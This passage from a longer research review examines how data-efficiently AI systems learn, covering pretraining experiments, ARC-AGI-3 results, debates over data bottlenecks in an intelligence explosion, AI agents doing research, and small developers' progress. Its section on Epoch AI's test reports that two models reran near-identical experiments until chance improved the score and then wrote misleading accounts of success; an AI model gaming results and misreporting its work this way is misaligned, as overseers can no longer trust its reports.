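| Average of unlimited models of unlimited size | 5.17× | Extrapolated |

In the 5.17-fold case, the predicted loss is 3.17, compared with 3.75 for the standard recipe. That raises the geometric average probability of the right token from about 2.4% to 4.2%. The earlier estimate for Chinchilla was about 14%, though on different text. So even with unlimited compute, a language model trained with these methods on as many words as a person encounters would predict text much less accurately than one trained on trillions.

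A smaller model can keep most of the gain. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into a single model with 300 million parameters, which kept 83% of the improvement.

Kim and colleagues got their biggest result in maths. They took an existing model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token maths dataset. Eight such models averaged together scored 40.6% across three maths tests, while a model trained on the full dataset with its creators' settings scored 39.2%. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

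This figure needs some care because the model trained on the full dataset didn't have the improved settings. With just 4 billion tokens, a smaller batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment) raised the average score from 30.6% to 34.5%. Repeating the data raised it to 35.8%, and averaging eight models to 40.6%. The starting model had also already learned a lot from ordinary pre-training. But the result is still a useful reply to Patel's claim about additional skills, since it suggests that developers can teach at least some of them with much less data than they normally use.

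#### Later methods

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* tested hiding random parts of the input so that the model couldn't rely on memorised details. Xu and colleagues estimate that adding this to strong weight decay helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Their most striking benchmark result was a gain of 10 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the model trained without hidden input had scored 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

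Another approach is to generate more text from the same documents. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a language model rewrite each of their 164,000 web documents up to 32 times. Training on the originals and rewrites reduced the real text needed by a factor of 1.48. Inserting generated explanations between the parts of each document, which turned it into one very long text, raised that factor to as much as 1.80. But the rewrites and explanations came from Llama 3.1, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the new model indirectly learned from much more than 200 million tokens.

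Yang and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this problem by training the text generator on the same collection. The generator learned to write one document from another related one. Training on its output gave models with 3 and 6 billion parameters up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text.

It isn't clear whether gains like these would last at the frontier. *Pre-training under infinite compute* predicts roughly constant savings as the amount of text grows, based on experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens. Qin and colleagues found that repeated and paraphrased text becomes less useful as models and datasets grow. Their extrapolation suggests that paraphrasing wouldn't help models with 7 billion parameters or more. The results may be compatible, because Qin and colleagues held the model's size fixed and didn't average several models. But their largest model had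 only 600 million parameters, so neither forecast is reliable for models thousands of times larger.

#### What BabyLM adds

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, roughly what a 13-year-old has encountered. In the first year, the organisers reported that the best entries outscored models trained on trillions of words in the contest's tests, which concentrate on grammar and language understanding. Many entrants tried training on easier text first, but this made little difference. Developers fixed that order in advance, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from letting a model select its own training text.

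In 2024, the best entry combined next-word prediction with filling in hidden words. The organisers found that entries using more training compute tended to do better. These contests show that a model can learn a lot about grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. They are much weaker evidence about expert knowledge or long reasoning, which developers care about more.

#### Comparing the gains with the gap

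If the gains from averaging unlimited models (5.17-fold), masked inputs (1.3-fold) and generated text (1.8-fold) could all be multiplied together, they would total about 12-fold and reduce the 50,000-fold gap in words to about 4,000-fold. The real combined gain would probably be smaller because improvements often overlap. Even if the 17.5-fold gain in maths applied to all of pre-training, a gap of almost 3,000-fold would remain.

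Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve, and the experiments so far support him. Kim and colleagues found that error fell at nearly the same rate with additional text under all three training recipes, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, so better training moved the curve without making it noticeably steeper. But the experiments cover only small models and a few ideas, so they don't show whether a better curve needs one deep insight or a combination of planning, memory and better assumptions.

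The methods tested here also use more compute. By the 6ND rule, eight passes over 200 million tokens with a 1.4-billion-parameter model take about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. That is over 1,000 times the compute needed to train a model of the usual size for that much text, with one parameter for every 20 tokens. If developers close the gap in this way, they will need fewer examples but more chips, which would favour companies with large data centres. Byrnes expects a new algorithm to save both data and compute. People's sample efficiency is evidence that the data saving is possible, but his claim about compute depends on separate estimates of how much calculation a brain does.

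### ARC-AGI-3 and learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly an AI system can learn something new after training. The benchmark consists of simple visual games on a 64 × 64 grid, without instructions. The player has to try things, work out the rules and the goal, and then carry out a plan. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 that the organisers use for their own tests, and 55 that they keep private for a competition.

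The score depends on the number of actions, including those the player uses to explore. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, divides the action count of a typical first-time human player by the AI's count and squares the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person on a level scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. An AI that beats the human count can score up to 115% on a level.

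People can solve every game. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Because of the squaring, a score that low doesn't mean that a model learned nothing. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100%, at least with the right software around it.

| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's own memory features |
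|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | below 1% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The set-ups differ in what the model retains between moves. In the Standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter score shows more of what a model can do in normal use.

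OpenAI had complained that the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history tripled the model's scores. The new score was 38.3%, which implies a starting score near 13%, so the official 7.8% probably isn't exactly comparable. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings that any customer can use but ruled out software built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Such software can hide a lack of learning. In one early test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with software that people had written for it and 0% on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reported.

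ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. At its maximum reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to still need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games. It now says that once a model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. This is strong evidence against the idea that current models can't learn unfamiliar things from little experience.

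*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) goes further and equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two can be very different for a learner as a whole, because the score counts moves in the game but leaves out the model's training data and how long it thinks before each move. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, an average of around $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each one completed. Astra needed little experience of each game partly because it could use a lot of compute on every move.

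Training on similar games could also have helped. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private test of interactive puzzles, called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on the benchmark. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on similar games, but they don't prove that Anthropic did this, and they aren't evidence about Astra.

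ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most work, and a player can learn everything it needs in one session. A new employee has to build up knowledge over months and still remember it the following year. Playing a game doesn't change Astra's parameters, so if it replays the game without its notes or saved reasoning, it has to work out the rules again.

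## Whether AI can keep advancing without learning as efficiently as people

Models need far more data than people do, but this may not slow progress much, because a developer can train a model once and then run many copies of it. Dwarkesh Patel imagines someone with a learning disability who has to read every public code repository on GitHub before he can program. Nobody would pay to train him, because he would be old before he finished and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can learn from all that code in one training run and use what it learned in billions of sessions.

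Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose a developer spends $20 million on expert examples and computing power to teach a model an accounting task, and each use then costs $1 to run. An employee can learn the task with $1,000 of training and does it for $21 in wages. Teaching the model costs 20,000 times as much. The cost per use is

F/n + v

where F is the cost of teaching the model, n is the number of uses and v is the running cost. If customers use the model 10 million times, each use costs $2 + $1 = $3. Ignoring the employee's training, the model becomes cheaper after $20 million / ($21 − $1) = 1 million uses.

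Now suppose a single laboratory has its own version of a task and needs it done only 2,000 times. At the same wages and training costs, an employee would cost $43,000. Running the model would cost $2,000, so the developer would have to teach it for less than $41,000, about 1/490 of the previous limit. The laboratories in Patel's earlier example, which each prepare their microscope slides differently, face this problem. A more sample-efficient model would make many more of these small tasks worth automating.

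Some tasks also change faster than training data can be built for them. If the data takes three months to build and the work changes every month, a larger budget doesn't help. Patel grants that it makes sense to teach models common tools such as web browsers in advance, but he thinks most jobs involve many small decisions that depend on the company and differ from day to day.

Models can learn some of these local variations from a prompt, so the difficult cases are those that require more experience than a prompt can hold. Nobody knows how much of the economy these cases make up, and Patel says the share depends more on the nature of jobs than on AI. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026.

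### Automating AI research first

Many developers expect to use data-hungry models to automate AI research, then have the automated researchers find a sample-efficient way of learning. They expect this to let AI do work that they can't train it for in advance.

This requires AI research to consist largely of tasks that a developer can train for. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks much of it does. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) argues that many of a researcher's tasks come down to work that takes a person a few hours. Clark points out that in 2022 AI systems could do tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, and in 2026 they could do tasks that take about 12 hours.

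In December 2025, Patel found the plan very implausible. People have tried to work out how to build AGI for most of a century, and he didn't see how an AI that learns worse than a child could do it. He compared the plan to a company that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. But researchers can build a machine that has an ability they lack, so Patel's objection works only if learning poorly also makes an AI a poor researcher. By June 2026, he was treating that as an open question.

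### Forethought's four data bottlenecks

Forethought examined the plan in a September 2026 essay and concluded that data shortages would slow a software intelligence explosion, but that it would still accelerate. Forethought assumes the explosion begins roughly at "AI-human parity", when an AI company could make as much research progress using only its AI systems as using only its human researchers. The essay covers four ways a lack of data might slow the explosion.

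Automating every job with today's methods might take millions of recorded examples of each one. Forethought agrees, but expects the automated researchers to have found a better learning algorithm by then. A system using that algorithm would need about as much experience as a person does, and people could supply that quickly. If 1,000 workers in an occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience.

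Training sets have also grown exponentially, which can't continue for long. Forethought thinks this limit matters little because an intelligence explosion would come from getting the same capabilities out of less compute and data. Researchers would run many more experiments, but they could reuse the same data in each.

A more serious problem arises once AI is better than the best people. Developers could no longer improve their data by copying experts or existing software, so AI systems would have to create better material themselves. They could think for a long time to produce demonstrations better than any they had seen, or set problems whose solutions they could check but not yet find. Forethought expects this to work, though it would be harder than copying experts. It adds that data in many areas is already near expert level, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably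 small.

Forethought calls the last bottleneck the "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer from the millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs people have written about it. If AI systems invent a replacement, no such material will exist for it. The same goes for new programming languages, and practice tasks that people built around today's research would become less useful.

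Inventing a method doesn't guarantee a deep understanding of it. Forethought notes that physicists understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917. An AI system might therefore match human researchers at using methods it inherited but be worse than them at using methods it invented.

The AI could write a few papers about its discovery and add them to the next model's training data. A person could learn the method from those papers, but a model that needs more data to learn would have to see it used in many different contexts. The AI researchers would have to generate many examples, and models often learn less well from synthetic text than from human writing. They could instead stick to methods that the models already know, but then they would miss promising ideas.

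The tax should shrink as learning methods improve. AI might eventually have an advantage with new methods, because human researchers would have no experience with them either, while thousands of AI copies could read about them and practise at the same time. Forethought would be surprised if all these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. It is less confident about the period before the explosion, when a shortage of examples of good research judgement might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

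### Whether progress would still accelerate

Forethought argues that each bottleneck makes every step of progress harder by roughly the same proportion. In its example, AI takes 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, then 1 month to reach superintelligence. With the bottlenecks, these steps might take 6 and 1.5 months. Both steps take 50% longer, but the second is still four times as fast as the first.

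This works if the slowdown is constant, but it could grow. The first new method might be a close relative of the transformer, so most human writing about AI would still be useful. Later methods might have much less in common with it. If t₁ and t₂ are the times that two successive steps would take without a data problem, and m₁ and m₂ are the factors by which the problem lengthens them, the ratio of the new times is

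(t₂/t₁) × (m₂/m₁)

Progress accelerates only if this is below 1. In Forethought's example, t₂/t₁ is 1/4, so the slowdown would have to become more than four times as severe between the two steps to prevent acceleration, which seems unlikely.

A more gradual explosion would be easier to hold back. In the earlier example with r = 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before. A slowdown factor that grew by 12% with each doubling would cancel this out. At that rate, the factor would rise from 1 to 2 over six doublings, and efficiency would still increase 64-fold, but progress wouldn't accelerate.

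There is reason to expect the tax to level off, since AI can't lose more than the whole benefit of its human training data. Progress could then accelerate again, so Forethought's conclusion is reasonable for the long run, as long as AI systems can still do useful research by then.

A reader of the essay suggested that an explosion might be difficult or impossible before AI learns roughly as efficiently as people, because researchers need good judgement about methods that keep changing. Forethought partly answers this in its notes. At first, people would keep doing the parts of research for which there is little data. Without people, AI systems would rely on constant checking and long reasoning, which Forethought admits would slow them down a lot. This reply is plausible for small improvements to known methods but less convincing for a new paradigm, where choosing what to try is a large part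 of the work.

### Reed's case for practice in the real world

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance research centre GovAI, makes a different objection in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He accepts that AI may automate AI research but doesn't think this would quickly lead to superintelligence in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Reed expects AI systems in an isolated data centre to keep improving on their own tests without becoming much more capable outside the data centre.

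Reed thinks models get good at what they can practise. They are good at coding partly because a program is itself text, and the internet is full of programs. For most other work, such as closing an investment deal or negotiating with an armed group, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of people doing it. Reed compares learning from this material to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of games. He argues that even a huge improvement in sample efficiency won't help when there is no relevant data.

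He also doubts that AI could make up for this with simulations. Researchers in the data centre would have trouble telling whether a simulation taught the right skill. Reed mentions SWE-bench, a coding test on which the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

Some of the information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows exactly what customers will buy until they have to choose, an argument Reed associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. Reed's example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but the plan is useless within minutes because the other players do things he didn't expect.

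Reed makes the same objection to the idea that AI researchers could design a system that learns on the job and then release it. He thinks the researchers would need to test learning algorithms on a wide range of real problems to tell which ones are better.

### Where Forethought and Reed disagree

Both expect AI to need real-world data before it can do most jobs. They disagree about how much it can learn before it gets that data, and how long the rest will take.

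Forethought distinguishes a trained model from the algorithm that trained it. AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Forethought therefore expects a learning algorithm that works on many different digital tasks to work on physical and social ones too. Researchers could develop it on maths and code, then test how quickly it learns accounting software or an old government IT system. Reed doubts that these tasks are varied enough to identify an algorithm that will work elsewhere.

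Forethought's historical examples are good evidence that a learning method can transfer to new areas, though the transformer needed large datasets in each one. The examples are weaker evidence that the method would remain sample-efficient when feedback is slow or unclear.

Reed's argument about zero data is less persuasive. A new employee also starts with no experience of the job, and how much practice they then need depends on their sample efficiency. His argument gives us reason to think that AI has to leave the data centre to learn most jobs, but not that learning them would then take long.

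His case is stronger where results take years. A thousand people can record 300 years of work in four months, but the recordings won't include any outcome that takes longer than that to appear. A company may need years to find out whether its strategy was right. Forethought's guess that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an explosion therefore seems most plausible for jobs with quick feedback.

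Difficulty getting data could also cause delays. A company may not want to give an AI developer the information that sets it apart from its competitors. Forethought replies that developers could pay, perhaps in shares, more than the company expects to earn, or train a private version that only that company can use. It admits that some managers would refuse anyway, and that employees might resist being replaced.

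Reed also thinks that AI research itself needs more real-world experience than most people assume. His examples in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* include running enormous computing clusters, coordinating dozens of research projects and making chips. He suspects that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. He expects delays like these to add several years.

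For software research, Forethought has the better argument. An AI company can watch its own systems fail at research and create new training tasks in response. Reed himself notes that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for coding. His chip-making example is relevant to AI progress in general, but a software intelligence explosion by definition doesn't depend on making more chips. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds RL environments for AI developers, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce experts and that rushing it would just produce "slop". If AI systems can't replace those experts, the explosion would start later.

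### How well AI does research now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the company's own measurements to estimate how often its AI agents succeed at research tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents were much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code for the systems that run finished models (25%).

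OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they gave the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For the report, researchers were also asked where their ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Post-training researchers still credited people with every idea they named.

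Faster work on individual tasks doesn't necessarily mean faster discovery. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether discovery had sped up. Its *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares records of algorithmic efficiency on seven problems, including training a small language model and multiplying matrices, and finds no clear acceleration.

Researchers outside the leading companies have tested whether agents can carry out whole projects. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that a paper by a system called The AI Scientist passed the first round of review at a machine-learning workshop. This is a low bar, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

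Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used more demanding reviewers. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each one to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

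The agents did all the engineering needed for the research, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing rented graphics chips that kept crashing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' first ideas were also similar to the original authors'.

The agents' judgement was much worse. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up good ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. AI reviewers identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Each finished with more than half its $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent the money in about two days and made many of the same mistakes.

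The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the results. Several of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. But the reviewers objected to basic flaws in the experiments, so their preference for their own approach probably doesn't explain the rejections.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test with a measurable goal. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of time on graphics chips to invent a post-training method. The benchmark was a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After adjusting for training time and excluding gains from repeated runs, Owen and Bye found that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models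 reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote misleading accounts of their success. GPT-6 Astra did better, but it had probably seen the human method in its training data.

A much larger experiment suggests a similar weakness in choosing ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes 936 agents from 35 laboratories that wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. People chose the general topics. A Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), describes a blind comparison of 202 of these studies with similar papers by people. The agents' studies scored higher for experimental rigour, 9.02 out of 10 against 7.00, but slightly lower for novelty, 7.05 against 7.45. Two AI systems did the scoring, so the small gap in novelty is weak evidence by itself.

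The search for a sample-efficient method might suit current agents better than open-ended research does. Agents could train models on a fixed amount of text, and an automatic checker could score each model by how well it predicts new text. According to Kirgis and colleagues, agents have already beaten experts at similar work, such as improving the training of models at the level of GPT-2. But a clear score only helps agents choose between ideas they already have. Epoch AI's task also had a clear score, and the agents still didn't find anything close to the human method.

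## What small and less well-funded developers have achieved

Small developers have come close to the best models of the day and have beaten them at narrow tasks, but since 2023 none has built the best general model. Coming close, winning at a narrow task and building the best general model take very different resources, so a group that can do one may be far from able to do another.

### Who has held the record since 2023

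Epoch AI tracks the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines over 50 benchmarks. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the start of September 2026, 18 models held the record. OpenAI built 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google two.

GPT-4 held the top spot on Epoch AI's list for 352 days. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days, and the median since GPT-4 has been about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new record, even one well within the margin of error. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 took the record with 162.5 points against 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro. No other company's model has topped the list, though the margins of error leave room for doubt in a few cases. xAI's Grok 4 came closest, scoring 0.6 points below the leader in July 2025. Grok 4 was also the largest training run to date, so its score is little evidence of what small developers can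 achieve.

The leaders haven't changed much since September. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS.

A new developer can take the record for the highest score. Anthropic, founded in 2021, first did so in February 2024, but by then Amazon and Google had committed billions of dollars to it. Large funding doesn't guarantee a record score, though. Meta's best model in the September data scored 155.2, seven points below the record.

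### DeepSeek's $5.6 million run

DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the usual example of a company doing a lot with a little. It released V3 in December 2024, and its technical report put the cost of training at

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour ≈ $5.6 million

The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. The number of hours looks plausible. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that takes 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To finish in that time, each chip would have had to run at about a third of its peak speed, which is normal for a well-run cluster.

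The $5.6 million covers V3's pre-training and post-training. DeepSeek said it left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and is calculated as if DeepSeek had rented the chips by the hour. Buying the 2,048 chips used to train V3 would cost around $60 million, at roughly $30,000 each. If final runs took 10–25% of DeepSeek's research and development compute, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, all of that compute would have cost roughly $22–56 million.

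Even so, V3 took only about one-eleventh as much training compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by the same rule, and it scored 133 on the index, compared with 129 for Llama.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and published its parameters and a description of its training. R1 scored higher than the preview of o1 that OpenAI had released four months earlier, but lower than the finished o1. This showed that a company with much less hardware could reproduce a major new method within months, at least once OpenAI had shown that it worked.

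DeepSeek hasn't been that close since. For each DeepSeek model, the table shows the first closed model that scored higher on Epoch AI's scale and how much earlier it came out.

| DeepSeek model | Score | First closed model with a higher score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3.5 months |
| R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 months |
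| V4 Pro, April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| V4 Pro, August 2026 update | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6 months |

These lags are rough estimates. The margin of error on V4 Pro's April score alone allows for a lag of anywhere from about 5 to 10 months. DeepSeek itself estimated 3 to 6 months, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

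Scoring close to the leading models on benchmarks also doesn't mean that a model is useful. SemiAnalysis claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas more recent Chinese models, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow rapidly.

Epoch AI estimates that V4 Pro took about 10^25 FLOP to train, three times as much as V3 but a seventh of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. V4 Pro and GPT-5 score within a point of each other. If the estimates are right, the compute needed to reach this level fell by a factor of seven in eight and a half months, or about 15-fold a year. That is near the bottom of MIRI's range for catching up.

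DeepSeek is weaker evidence of what developers who are short of money can achieve. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on shipping advanced chips to China. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* quotes the remark and estimates that the US has about a tenfold advantage in compute and a lead of about seven months in capability. So DeepSeek has shown how much a skilled team can do with limited compute, but its chief executive thinks more chips would help.

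### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, and by 8 points on its index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

An estimate of four months may be too low. The record has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months. The estimate depends on how one converts a difference in scores into time. Interconnects uses the same index to estimate that the gap has been roughly three to seven months since R1.

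The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. It also gives a lag of about 7 months on a visual test using photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

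All of these tests have weaknesses. Interconnects points out that evaluators usually give a model a command line and a fixed token limit, whereas developers train their models to work inside more elaborate coding tools. Developers may also tune their models to public benchmarks, which would make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Private tests tend to show a larger gap.

A more basic problem is that these figures describe whichever open model is best at the time. Other developers are much further behind:

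- Mistral, the leading French developer, released Medium 3.5 in April 2026. It scored slightly below o1, which was 16 months old.
- Thinking Machines, a well-funded American start-up, released Inkling in July 2026. It scored slightly below GPT-5, which was 11 months old.
- INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect and its partners trained in 2024 on machines scattered around the world, scored about the same as a small Meta model from 21 months earlier.

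Some open-weight developers, such as Alibaba and Nvidia, are well funded. The short lag is good evidence that followers with a lot of talent and a fair amount of hardware can keep up, but weak evidence about whether a group with neither could.

#### What distillation may explain

Distillation could explain some of the catching up, although Lambert thinks it helps mainly at the start of post-training. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, was between four and five months behind on Epoch AI's index. But The Decoder reports that when AISI and its American counterpart tested it on offensive cyber tasks, they found it a long way behind the leading US models. K3 couldn't manage the hardest levels of one of the tests, ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards exploiting 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome.

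The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain K3's weaker results on hacking tasks. A rival can copy only the outputs of a public model, and American companies block many of the most dangerous cyber requests. A distilled model might therefore be good at ordinary tasks and weaker at those blocked in the original. That would fit K3's results, but so would the simpler explanation that Moonshot spent less effort on hacking. K3 also did better than GLM-5.2 on these tasks.

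### The Tiny Recursive Model

Small groups have had much more success on narrow tasks. In October 2025, a single researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal published the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters that beat many large language models on a well-known set of puzzles (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025, *Less is More*).

The model solves a puzzle by revising a draft answer over and over. It works with the puzzle x, a current answer y, and a set of numbers z that serve as working notes:

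1. The network f updates its notes several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the previous notes: z ← f(x, y, z).
2. It then uses the notes to revise the answer: y ← f(y, z).
3. It goes back to the first step with the new answer and notes.

The same two-layer network makes every update. If it updates the notes six times and then revises the answer once, repeats this cycle three times per round, and does 16 rounds, the puzzle passes through 2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672 layers of calculation. A conventional network would need separate parameters for each of those layers, but this one reuses the same few million. After each round of training, the training process scores the network's latest answer against the correct solution.

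An earlier system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, used 27 million parameters and two networks, one for quick updates and one for slow ones. The Tiny Recursive Model replaced these with a single shared network, which raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 from 40.3% to 44.6%, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that each system learned from only about a thousand examples, without pre-training on text. A network can easily memorise the answers to so few examples. To reduce this, the Tiny Recursive Model uses a running average of its parameters (*Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, 2026).

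ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the predecessors of ARC-AGI-3, contain static puzzles instead of games. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that a model with less than 0.01% of the parameters of DeepSeek R1, o3-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored all three, with 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

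This is a success for a new idea on very little hardware, but the network isn't a general intelligence. It turns one grid into another, and a version trained on Sudoku must be retrained before it can solve mazes. It can't read instructions or answer questions. The method also suits problems with a single correct answer that can be compared with each draft during training. Many such problems need little computation anyway. For example, an ordinary program can solve any Sudoku by trying numbers and backtracking, without any learning.

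Seven million parameters couldn't hold much general knowledge either. At two bytes each, they take up 14 megabytes. Even Byrnes, who thinks AGI could run on a gaming chip, allows up to 12.5 gigabytes for what a brain has learned, about 900 times as much.

A larger version might do more, but that isn't certain. In one experiment that *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* cites, giving the network more kinds of internal notes lowered its accuracy from 87.4% to 77.6%. Researchers have since proposed at least half a dozen related designs. To matter for AGI, one of them would have to keep its advantage over ordinary transformers as the model and the range of tasks grow.

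### Start-ups betting on new ideas

Investors have put billions of dollars into companies that hope to find better general methods. Flapping Airplanes, founded in San Francisco in late 2025, has no product yet but aims to train AI with much less data and computing power. It raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its value in January, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026).

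One of its founders, Asher Spector, expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of chips and data, which would make any saving valuable. He says getting even 10% more out of each chip would be worth a lot, and the company has been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. The founders aren't claiming that AGI needs little hardware, so investing in the company is consistent with the view that AGI needs large infrastructure.

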